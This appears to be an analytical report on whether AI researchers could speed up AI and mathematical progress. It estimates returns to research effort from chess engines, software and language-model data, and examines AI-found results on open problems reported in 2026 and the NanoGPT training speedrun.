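Most advantages of AI researchers, such as working around the clock and sharing notes instantly, are level effects. In the feedback loop, a tenfold gain of this kind cuts the time for every doubling to a tenth, but each doubling still takes 19% longer than the last if r is 0.8. Slope effects, such as escaping the burden of knowledge and adding copies that are as capable as the earlier ones, would change that 19%.

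Jones argues that, for anything measured in percentage growth, such as chips or the economy, a single burst of AI capability speeds up progress more at first than later, because β is above zero in both cases.

But a level effect can last a long time. With β at 1.25, a tenfold gain wears off only after software has become 10,000 times as efficient, since 10,000^0.25 is 10. For a forecast of the next few years, the size of the initial jump may well matter more than whether r is slightly above or below 1. If AI's judgement kept improving from model to model, the repeated one-time gains would be hard to distinguish from a change in slope.

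### What each view predicts

The three explanations for falling research productivity predict different things about AI.

| What to look at | Depletion | Burden of knowledge | Weaker recruits and crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields where AI helps most | Those that people have searched least | Those with the most to learn and the largest teams | Those where the number of researchers grew fastest |
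| Human researchers whom AI tools help most | No difference by age | Newcomers, who would start younger and need fewer colleagues | The less able, whatever their age |
| One unchanging AI system working on one problem | Returns fall as fast as they did for humans | Returns fall more slowly than they did for humans | Returns fall more slowly than human headcounts would suggest |

Comparing how well AI does in different fields is the easiest test to run, but also the one most likely to be misread. AI will do well in mathematics and software whichever view is right, because nearly all the work in those fields is digital. A fair test would compare fields that are equally digital but differ in how much a researcher has to know.

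Comparing researchers by age has a similar problem. If young researchers gain more from AI, they may just be using it more. Bao and colleagues found that highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, even though they rated them no lower. It would be stronger evidence if young researchers also began to make their first discoveries at a younger age, in smaller teams and across a wider range of topics.

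The test with one unchanging system is the cleanest because it rules out several explanations that apply to human researchers. The system doesn't need a longer education as the field advances, and its average ability doesn't fall. If researchers keep the number of copies and the computing power constant, falling returns must come mainly from the problem itself, although the accumulating results could still overload the system's memory. Trammell proposes a complementary experiment that would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time. One suitable problem is making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Varying the number of agents would help to measure λ, and letting a group of constant size continue for longer would help to measure β.

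A burst of discoveries when AI first enters a field would be consistent with both depletion and the burden of knowledge. If depletion is right, AI could produce the burst by testing far more ideas than people had, or by searching where they hadn't looked. It could also produce one under the burden of knowledge, by combining results that no single person had known. The two views predict different results only as the work continues. With the numbers from the feedback loop, the fifth doubling would take 32 times as much effort as the first if AI faces the same β as humans, but only about nine times as much if it escapes the burden of knowledge.

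## What AI progress made by human researchers shows

Until recently, people did nearly all AI research, so we can estimate r for AI from the field's history. As with chips, the simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

### Estimates from chess and other software

The best data come from the chess engine Stockfish. Its developers record how much each new version improves the engine's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, and log every test of a proposed change on a shared system. Erdil and colleagues converted the rating gains into the extra computing power that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests per day as the measure of research effort. They estimate an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is a little below 1, the level at which a feedback loop on fixed hardware would keep its pace,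 but the standard error is too large to rule out a value above 1.

Dividing the annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency (55%) by the annual growth in the number of tests (23%) gives 2.4, almost three times the estimated r of 0.83. This ratio equals r only once progress has settled at a rate that the growth in effort can sustain. If r is 0.83, tests growing by 23% a year could sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, partly because its efficiency jumped when its developers added neural networks.

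For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and a count of people publishing in the field. They started from a wide range of possible values for r, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and used those few numbers to narrow it. The growth in researchers shown in the table is the rate their figures imply.

| Field and period | Time for efficiency to double | Growth in researchers per year | Median r | 90% range |
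|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Logic solvers, which look for values that make a set of logical conditions true, have much higher estimated returns to research effort than computer vision, even though they improved much more slowly, because so few people joined the field. But their doubling time was inferred, not measured directly. It combines the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a claim in another study's abstract that software contributed at least as much as hardware.

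The count of vision researchers is also doubtful. It includes only authors of papers on both computer vision and deep learning, and there were few such authors in 2012. Someone who had worked on vision for 20 years and then switched to neural networks would count as a new researcher. This probably exaggerates the growth in effort and makes the estimate of r too low.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to chess because the chess data are much better. It also notes that the figures for different fields measure different kinds of efficiency. The vision figure measures the computing power needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs. The feedback loop depends instead on the cost of running a trained system.

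Forethought collected these estimates and added a rough one for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Forethought then adjusted for gains that the estimates leave out. Counting the gains from fine-tuning and similar methods, on top of those from better training, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and counting abilities that earlier systems lacked might raise it by another factor of two. Forethought's best guess was then 1 to 4, which it cut to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips. All of these adjustments are judgements rather than measurements.

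### Estimates for language models

Newer estimates for language models use data from AI companies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* focuses mainly on the cost of running a model, but three of the four estimates it pools concern training. It concludes that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading companies grew 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives an r of just over 1.

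*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts both computing power and staff as research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, as has training efficiency, so the paper estimates r at 1.

The estimate for efficiency could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion. Epoch AI guesses that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, including improvements made after the main training run, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. If effort triples each year, tenfold growth in efficiency gives an r of 2.1, and the 80% range gives an r between 0.6 and 3.6. These estimates of r also rely on simple division, which gave nearly three times the right answer for chess.

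### A young field with less to learn

Deep learning became the dominant approach in AI only after 2012, and some newcomers have reached the frontier quickly. Alex Krizhevsky was a graduate student when he built AlexNet. Aidan Gomez, one of the eight authors of the Transformer paper, was an undergraduate intern. Deep learning also made some older knowledge unnecessary, because neural networks learn visual features that researchers used to design by hand. If the burden of knowledge were the main reason for falling research productivity, productivity should have fallen slowly in this field.

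Research productivity in computer vision fell very fast. The efficiency of computer vision doubled every nine months while the number of authors grew by nearly 90% a year. If progress was steady, research productivity halved about every 13 months, compared with every 13 years in the US economy.

But vision also improved far faster than the economy, so it is fairer to compare how much research productivity falls each time the technology doubles. With λ at 1, it fell by 38% per doubling in vision, 13% in chips and 91% in the US economy. Chip engineers almost certainly have more to learn than vision researchers, yet research productivity fell less per doubling in chips. This is limited evidence against the burden of knowledge as the main cause, because the two fields differ in many other ways.

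One of those differences is how quickly people joined. If the number of researchers grows by 89% a year and nobody leaves, 47% of them are new in any given year. Inexperience can't explain a continuing fall in productivity if growth is steady, because the share of beginners stays constant and lowers output per person by the same proportion every year. For inexperience to explain the fall, newcomers would have to get weaker over time, or the field's growth would have to accelerate.

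Crowding is a more plausible explanation. If λ is 0.5 rather than 1, crowding explains half of the fall (measured in logarithms), leaving a fall of only 21% per doubling. Researchers are likely to duplicate each other's work in a field whose workforce nearly doubles every year, particularly when so many of them work on the same few topics, as Lu and colleagues found in computer science.

The burden of knowledge also seems to be growing in AI. In 12 long-running AI journals and conferences, papers had more authors and more references in 2023 than in 1983. Among prominent preprints, both numbers have risen even faster since 2012. Both increases are among the trends that Benjamin Jones's theory predicts.

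But changes in publishing habits could produce the same trends. Graduate students now need more papers to get a job, and they can easily get them by putting their names on one another's work. Reference lists may be longer because reviewers expect more citations, or because search engines make papers easier to find. Teams may also have grown because large training runs need more engineers. Jones had stronger evidence for inventors because he also showed that they were starting later and changing fields less often. Similar data on the people behind major AI advances would be more informative than counts of authors. If their age at their first important result has stayed the same since 2012, the burden is unlikely to have grown much.

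Chess separates the explanations better because effort is measured by the number of tests rather than the number of people. Computers run the tests, so researchers needing more education or new recruits being weaker wouldn't change the amount of effort in a test. Even so, Erdil and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of Stockfish's efficiency cut the progress from a given number of tests by 28%. People came up with most of the changes to test, so some of this decline could be because their suggestions got worse. But it is hard to see why they would have got much worse in 11 years on an open project that anyone could join, so most of the decline is probably due to depletion.

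The chess data also show crowding, even though they count tests rather than researchers. Twice as many tests produced only about 31% more progress, which corresponds to a λ of 0.39. An AI that took over Stockfish and ran more tests at once might well face similar diminishing returns. Erdil and colleagues warn that people may run more tests when the program looks easy to improve, which would distort both estimates.

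### Computing power for experiments

Human researchers had rapidly growing computing power throughout this period, which may explain much of what they achieved. The number of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments. If these experiments produced the progress, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve much less than the historical record suggests.

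A common way to allow for this is to weight each input by its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With a weight of one third, doubling the number of researchers on the same chips would increase research effort by only 26%. In a feedback loop on fixed hardware, where better software increases only the number of researchers, this cuts the effective r to a third of its original value.

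| Growth in efficiency per year | r if effort triples each year | Effective r with fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Figures for OpenAI alone give almost the same result. From 2022 to 2025, its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold. With efficiency tripling each year, r is just under 1 before the correction and about 0.3 after it. On these numbers, progress on fixed hardware would slow unless efficiency has been growing much faster than most estimates suggest.

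The correction may be too large, because better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If training a model of a given quality takes half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many such experiments. Both inputs then grow with efficiency, and the threefold cut disappears. Forethought adds that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

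This works only if small experiments are good enough. If ideas have to be tested on models nearly as large as the best current ones, and those always use whatever chips are available, better software won't allow more tests. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as a useful experiment. In the paper's basic model, researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, but in a second model, which accounts for the size of the best AI models over time, each is of little use without the other.

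*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats computing power as the only input to algorithmic progress. It forecasts AI's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. In the paper's model, if computing power grew half as fast, time horizons would also grow half as fast. Including researchers as a second input only changes the reduction in growth from 50% to about 45%. But the model assumes that computing power drives progress, so its forecast can't be evidence for that assumption.

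*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a survey by Katja Grace of older software for chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. Over several decades, gains from better algorithms were about 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. This similarity suggests that the two are connected. Better hardware may let people try more complex ideas, some of which turn out to be more efficient. However, fields that attract money tend to get both better computers and more researchers, which could produce the same pattern even if the hardware didn't help anyone find better algorithms.

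### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Computing power can also make an old idea more valuable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, undid well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half of the computing power. The separate gains multiply to about 22, but the improvements overlapped, and together they made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an older design.

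That design was the LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time and was standard before the Transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with size. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend holds for larger models, the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale used in 2017 and several hundredfold at the scale used in 2023.

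The other large gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published advice on how to divide computing power between making a model larger and training it on more text. The advice was based on small models and gave too little weight to text. In 2022, DeepMind published better advice, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it. The error hardly mattered for small models, but by 2023 correcting it gave a 3.7-fold gain.

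In total, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023.

| Source of the gain, at the scale of 2023 | Gain in efficiency | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| All other improvements | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |

The first two account for 88% of the doublings, which changes what r measures. If nobody had had any new ideas after 2017 but companies had kept training larger Transformers, their models would still have become more efficient every year compared with an LSTM of the same size. Anyone estimating r by simple division would have credited each year's gain to that year's researchers.

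Gundlach and colleagues show how much measured progress can depend on the baseline, using mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. As these models get larger, their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers, which means no improvement relative to them.

How much algorithms improve when computing power is fixed depends on the level at which it is fixed. At a small scale (about 10^16 calculations per training run), Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings. At the scale of 2023, the same ideas produce 11.7 doublings. So a laboratory with a large and constant supply of chips could have made a great deal of progress if it had thought of the Transformer, but most of that progress would have come in a single jump. In the six years after the jump, the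 other ideas add up to a little over three doublings, or about 46% a year, far slower than the usual estimate of threefold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly summarizes the progress as the Transformer plus perhaps another tenfold gain since 2018 from changes to the core learning algorithm. It relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so it isn't independent support.

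The evidence for the growing advantage of Transformers is good at the sizes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. But their largest model had 29 million parameters, and they extended the trend to training runs many thousands of times as large. They also acknowledge that nobody has worked much on finding the best settings for large LSTMs, which might do better than the trend suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that the Chinchilla gain instead comes from assuming that the later advice is right and calculating what it would have saved.

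### Better data

The experiments also leave out most of the improvement in training data, which may be as important as either explanation. In its survey of software progress, Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the later model would be almost a million times as efficient, but their algorithms don't look that different. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to filtered text and examples written by other models. OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data.

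If better data explain much of the gain, existing estimates of r probably leave out a lot of the effort. Someone who writes difficult physics problems for a model to practise on contributes to progress but doesn't appear in a count of AI researchers. Efficiency can also be greatly overstated when a small model learns from a large one's answers, because developers usually count only the computing power for the small model.

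On the other hand, data could make progress less dependent on chips. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in the computing power used to train them, which is easier to explain with better data than with ideas that need a larger scale. AI researchers might be able to produce much of that data themselves.

### How much escaping human limits would add

These results suggest that the historical β for AI could be too high or too low for AI researchers. It is too high if it includes human limits that AI researchers would escape. It may also be too low, because growing computing power kept making new ideas available. As Forethought points out, human researchers may have picked the easy ideas at each new scale and then moved on to the next. On fixed hardware, researchers would have to keep working at the same scale, and the remaining ideas might get harder to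 find much faster than they ever have.

The first error is probably the smaller one in AI. Escaping the burden of knowledge would raise r from 1 to 1.1 if the burden made up a tenth of β, and to 1.3 if it made up a quarter. Nobody has measured its share, but a tenth seems more plausible than a quarter in a field where undergraduates have helped make major discoveries. Adding equally able copies could raise r further if human recruits have been getting weaker, but there is little evidence of such a decline in AI.

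Fixed computing power, by contrast, could cut r from 1 to 0.3. So whether progress in AI research would accelerate depends more on how much researchers can learn from small experiments than on how much of the past slowdown came from human limits. Human limits may matter more in fields such as pure mathematics, where people have far more to learn and the work has never depended much on computing power.

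## What AI systems found in mathematics and algorithms where humans were stuck

When mathematicians make no progress on a problem for decades, there may be nothing left to find, or the solution may need more knowledge, patience or imagination than people have brought to it. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved many such problems, and the solutions can show which explanation was right in those cases. The largest release came on October 6, when OpenAI published 372 groups of results from an unreleased model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The theory of algorithms provides the clearest cases, because researchers there can sometimes prove how much improvement is still possible.

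### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform takes *n* samples of a signal, such as a sound, and calculates how strong each of *n* frequencies is. Every output depends on every sample, so the obvious method takes about *n*² operations. In 1965, Cooley and Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which splits the samples into two halves, transforms each half and combines the results. Splitting the halves repeatedly gives log₂ *n* rounds of about *n* operations each, or *n* log₂ *n* in total. For a million samples, that is about 20 million operations instead of a trillion.

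Over the next six decades, people improved this total by no more than a constant factor. They also could not rule out a larger improvement, except under extra restrictions. In 1973, for example, Jacques Morgenstern proved that about n log n operations are necessary if the method never multiplies by a number larger than one.

OpenAI's October release included a method showing that the number of operations can grow more slowly than n log n. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives the new count as n × (log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For a million samples, that would save less than a thousandth of one operation, even if the method had no other overhead.

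On November 24, OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough to compute a Fourier transform and that no method can use fewer, as Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. The upper and lower bounds match except for a factor of an arbitrarily small power of log n. The proof applies to linear circuits, the standard theoretical model, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two numbers already available.

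The new method starts from the Walsh-Hadamard transform, a relative of the Fourier transform whose weights are all plus or minus one. It processes many inputs together and calculates nearly all of the answer from a polynomial of fairly low degree. The polynomial fails at a few predictable positions, which the method repairs separately. The proof of the limit turns any small circuit into a matrix with a simple structure, then shows that the Fourier transform is too complicated to have that structure unless the circuit has at least about n√(log n) operations.

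People were stuck until October because they had missed something. Seven weeks later, in November, almost nothing was left to find, so any searcher would now be stuck. Like the limit on sorting by comparisons, this limit applies only to the task as stated, and a different model of computation might allow further improvement.

The practical gain is small. Even a perfect implementation could save at most a factor of four or five for a million samples, and Maier warns that the method may multiply by huge or numerically delicate numbers. Morgenstern's theorem implies that any method this fast must use some multipliers larger than one. This may be partly why people missed it, since engineers want methods that keep rounding errors small.

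### How well experts judged what was left

Experts made the opposite mistake about matrix multiplication, expecting more improvement than was possible. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in the late 1960s, and later work brought it down to about 2.37. OpenAI's model reached 2.25 in October by a completely different approach, and in November it proved that 2.25 is the limit. Many experts had expected the limit to be 2, and Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that colleagues expressed extreme confidence in that figure. Humans had already achieved more than four fifths of the possible reduction, so the idea of depletion fits this problem much better than it fits the Fourier transform.

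Experts again underestimated what was possible with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026.

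| Task | Best human method | AI's method | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform of n samples | n log n | about n√(log n) | about n√(log n), for linear circuits |
| Multiplying two n × n matrices | about n^2.37 | n^2.25 | n^2.25 |
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^(cn) | 2^(n log log n / √(log n)), with a constant in the exponent | none (P versus NP is still open) |

The last of these methods is useless in practice. If the constant is 1, the exponent for a million variables is still 97% of n, and it falls to half of n only at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the technique practical solvers already use. Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, calls such algorithms "galactic" and finds that most of AI's recent algorithmic discoveries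 are of this type. The estimates of r for software are based on measurements of efficiency, which would show no progress from the new 3-SAT method, so a count of famous problems solved can't replace them.

The idea behind the ETH refutation was within human reach. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, according to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) in Computational Complexity, and a month later Cook described another in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). People couldn't have reworked the idea so quickly if it had been too complicated for them. Still, simplifying a proof is much easier than finding it, because the simplifier knows that a proof exists and roughly how it works.

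Researchers may have stopped looking because they believed the exponential time hypothesis. A two-year-old draft published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists reasons for believing similar conjectures. One is that many people had tried and failed to find a fast method, with the caveat that this isn't mathematical evidence. Their failure looks like even weaker evidence now that the exponential time hypothesis has been refuted.

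### Breadth, persistence or volume of search

If AI succeeded because it knows more than any one person, that would support the view that people were stuck because of the burden of knowledge. If it succeeded by trying more things, the ideas may have been just as hard for AI to find, but it searched faster.

The Unique Games Conjecture doesn't fit either explanation neatly. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as 3-SAT) to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In messages published by her husband, Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse*, she says that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction, where she would have expected one of two other codes. A code here is a way of writing out a solution so that a checker can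 catch errors by reading only a few symbols.

Moshkovitz also complains that the paper's citations are often irrelevant, which makes it hard to tell how much the model used earlier work. Broad mathematical knowledge may still have helped, but the code was new, so it couldn't have come from the literature. She suspects that a proof with a more natural code is possible. If so, people were not stuck for lack of this particular idea.

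The best case for the value of broad training comes from number theory. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they lie on its centre line. OpenAI's October release excluded zeros from an eighth of the strip on each side, whereas earlier results had excluded them only from a narrowing sliver. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the paper reporting the result presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Benjamin Jones expects this sort of discovery from a model trained on everything. But the result supports his theory only if few people knew both methods, and specialists in the same field may well have known both.

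The same release contains a proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether an algorithm can determine which equations have solutions. The proof covers solutions in fractions and relies on two other new results from the release. A human mathematician would normally need months to absorb two such results before building on them, but AI could use them at once, which is the advantage Jones's theory predicts.

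Persistence is easiest to see in the proof of a generalised form of the full Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models in November. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Someone writing a hundred lines a day would need more than 470 years to produce that much. But Lean code spells out every step, so its length reflects the work of checking a proof more than how the models found it.

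The amount of searching should matter most when a single example settles the question. In September, Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude had taken days to beat a record that mathematicians had spent years reaching. Such cases were a minority in the October release, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

The amount of computing power used also suggests that OpenAI didn't solve these problems by brute force alone. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this costs between $100 and $1,000. Some results may have cost much more, however, and the result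 on the zeta function didn't come from the standard procedure.

On November 23, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Anthropic's has the stronger bound, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, so one is unlikely to be a copy of the other. Two companies would be unlikely to have a proof on the same day if finding it took rare luck. Both companies' models had probably just become able to solve problems of this difficulty, although OpenAI could also have hurried out a finished proof after seeing Anthropic's. Either way, the second proof added much less than the first, and this kind of crowding already affects human researchers.

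### Success rates on lists of open problems

A list of solved problems is weak evidence of how hard they were unless the failures are listed too. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in August, it said that each had cost less than $2,000 and that there had been no progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried. *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a number theorist's blog, repeated a rumour that the number was about 500. OpenAI did give a total in October.

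| Test in 2026 | Problems attempted | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second batch, June | 10 | 6 or 7 | 60–70% |
| OpenAI's August release | about 500 (a rumour) | 10 | about 2% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372, some only in part | about 9% |

The First Proof figures come from Howlett (2026), *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, and are for the best model on a set of research-level questions. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. These numbers don't form a trend, because the problems, models and budgets were all different. The October figure is also generous, because OpenAI counts 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Counting only the full solutions lowers the success rate to about 6%.

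If every attempt in October used three hours of thinking, each published result took about 32 hours including failed attempts, or very roughly $1,000 to $11,000. That is still cheap for problems on which people had spent years. The simplest version of depletion, in which a problem needs a fixed amount of work whoever does it, can't easily explain this unless three hours of the model's thinking contain an enormous amount of work.

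Many problems that people would have ranked far apart in difficulty seem to be about equally easy for AI. Leech and colleagues report that the October results include solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, as ranked by AI models. Even if OpenAI's model had attempted all 500, its success rate would have been 18%, about twice its rate on the whole list. Important problems are not always the hardest, and some of the 90 solutions may be partial. But many people have usually tried and failed to solve famous problems, so the success rate on them would probably be lower if AI and people found the same problems hard.

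Some problems must still be hard for AI, since mathematical problems can be arbitrarily hard. Nobody outside the AI companies can say which ones. The answer changes quickly as models improve, and a count of failures doesn't show what the failed problems have in common. Fortnow believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and didn't imagine that within five years it would be finding the proofs itself. He no longer tries to predict what it will prove next.

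A company could learn much more by giving an unchanged model the same list again. Suppose the model had a 9.3% chance of solving each of the 4,000 problems on each attempt. The first round would produce about 372 solutions, and a second round on the unsolved problems would produce about 337 more. If instead 300 of the problems were easy, with a 90% chance of success, and the rest had a chance of just under 3%, the first round would still produce about 372 solutions, but the second would produce only about 125. The size of the drop would show how quickly the model was running out of problems that were easy for it. OpenAI has published only the combined result of its attempts.

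### Why a burst says little about the slope

A large one-time improvement in the searcher (a level effect) produces a burst of discoveries whatever happens to difficulty afterwards. Suppose a field's problems come in tiers, and people have solved the easier ones. The next tier would take them ten years, and each one after that twice as long as the last. A new AI system then solves that next tier in ten days. Each later tier also takes the system twice as long as the last if it faces the same rising difficulty as people, but might take only 1.5 times as long if it escapes some of the limits that slowed them down.

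| Time since the AI started | Levels solved, if each takes twice as long | Levels solved, if each takes 1.5 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year | 5 | 7 |
| 3 years | 6 | 9 |
| 10 years | 8 | 12 |

After a month, the two cases look the same, because in both the AI has done what would have taken people 30 years. The difference in slope becomes obvious only later, and most of the results discussed here appeared within two months. The models also changed during that time, so even a steady flow of solutions could be a series of bursts from successive models.

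The evidence on what happens after a burst of discoveries is mixed. In the linear-circuit model, there is almost nothing left to find about how the number of operations needed for the Fourier transform grows with input size. But the framework behind that proof also led to the limit on matrix multiplication, and four other papers in the October release cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Discoveries that make other discoveries easier could slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find. However, human discoveries have always done that too, and research productivity still fell. Showing that ideas get harder to find more slowly for AI would require evidence that its discoveries help later work more than human ones did, or that it makes better use of them.

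## What AI systems have achieved in AI research itself

Mathematicians seldom record how much effort went into a result, so a list of solved problems can't show how quickly returns diminish. AI research has a few better-documented cases. The closest to a controlled test is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Contestants all use eight chips of the same type and train until the model reaches a loss of 3.28, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Because the chips and the target are fixed, nobody can set a record just by buying more computing power.

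### The NanoGPT speedrun

*Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), classifies every NanoGPT speedrun record up to March 2026. In a little under two years, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a long plateau in the middle of that period.

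| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Halvings of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 min | 3 min | 3.9 |
| January to July 2025 | 3 min | about 3 min | almost none |
| July to about October 2025 | about 3 min | 2 min 20 s | 0.4 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2 min 20 s | 1 min 26 s | 0.7 |

The first 20 records, set by January 2025, cut the time by an average of about 13% each, and the next 57 by about 1.3% each. Records also became more frequent, rising from about two and a half a month to four. With Pareto draws from a fixed distribution, Kortum's model predicts instead that records get rarer while each one improves on the last by the same percentage.

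One likely reason is that the training code has many parts, which contributors can improve separately and by small amounts. Another is that the first contributors could borrow from a whole literature. By METR's classification, techniques taken straight from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques made it a further 3 times as fast, and ideas invented in the contest a further 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention (the Muon optimiser, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training), compared with a third of the later records.

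So contributors seem to have depleted at least one stock of ideas, those the field had already published, and then had to come up with their own. The burden of knowledge can hardly explain a tenfold fall in the gain per record, because nobody's education got much longer in two years. But METR doesn't know how many hours people put in. If a typical record took a month in 2024 and an evening in 2026, research productivity fell much less than the gain per record did.

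The contest also suggests how fast methods improve at a fixed small scale. METR cites two analyses that go back to the 2019 training of GPT-2, the original version of this model. Both find that the computation needed has fallen 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. This is well below the usual estimate of threefold for leading models, and not far from the 46% a year that Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply for ideas after the Transformer.

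AI agents had contributed to four of the 77 records, each time with a human co-contributor. One agent sped up how the chips share work, another combined several steps of the loss calculation, and a third improved how the chips read memory. The fourth, a system called Station, changed the training schedule and found that the compiled code was silently ignoring one of its settings. People had missed that bug for months, a small example of an improvement that was hard for humans to find because they had overlooked it, rather than because improvements were scarce.

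METR rates all four contributions as shallow or moderate, meaning none involved a novel idea or an unexpected use of an idea from another field. Recent human records looked similar, though, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. By August, the number of contributions had risen to five.

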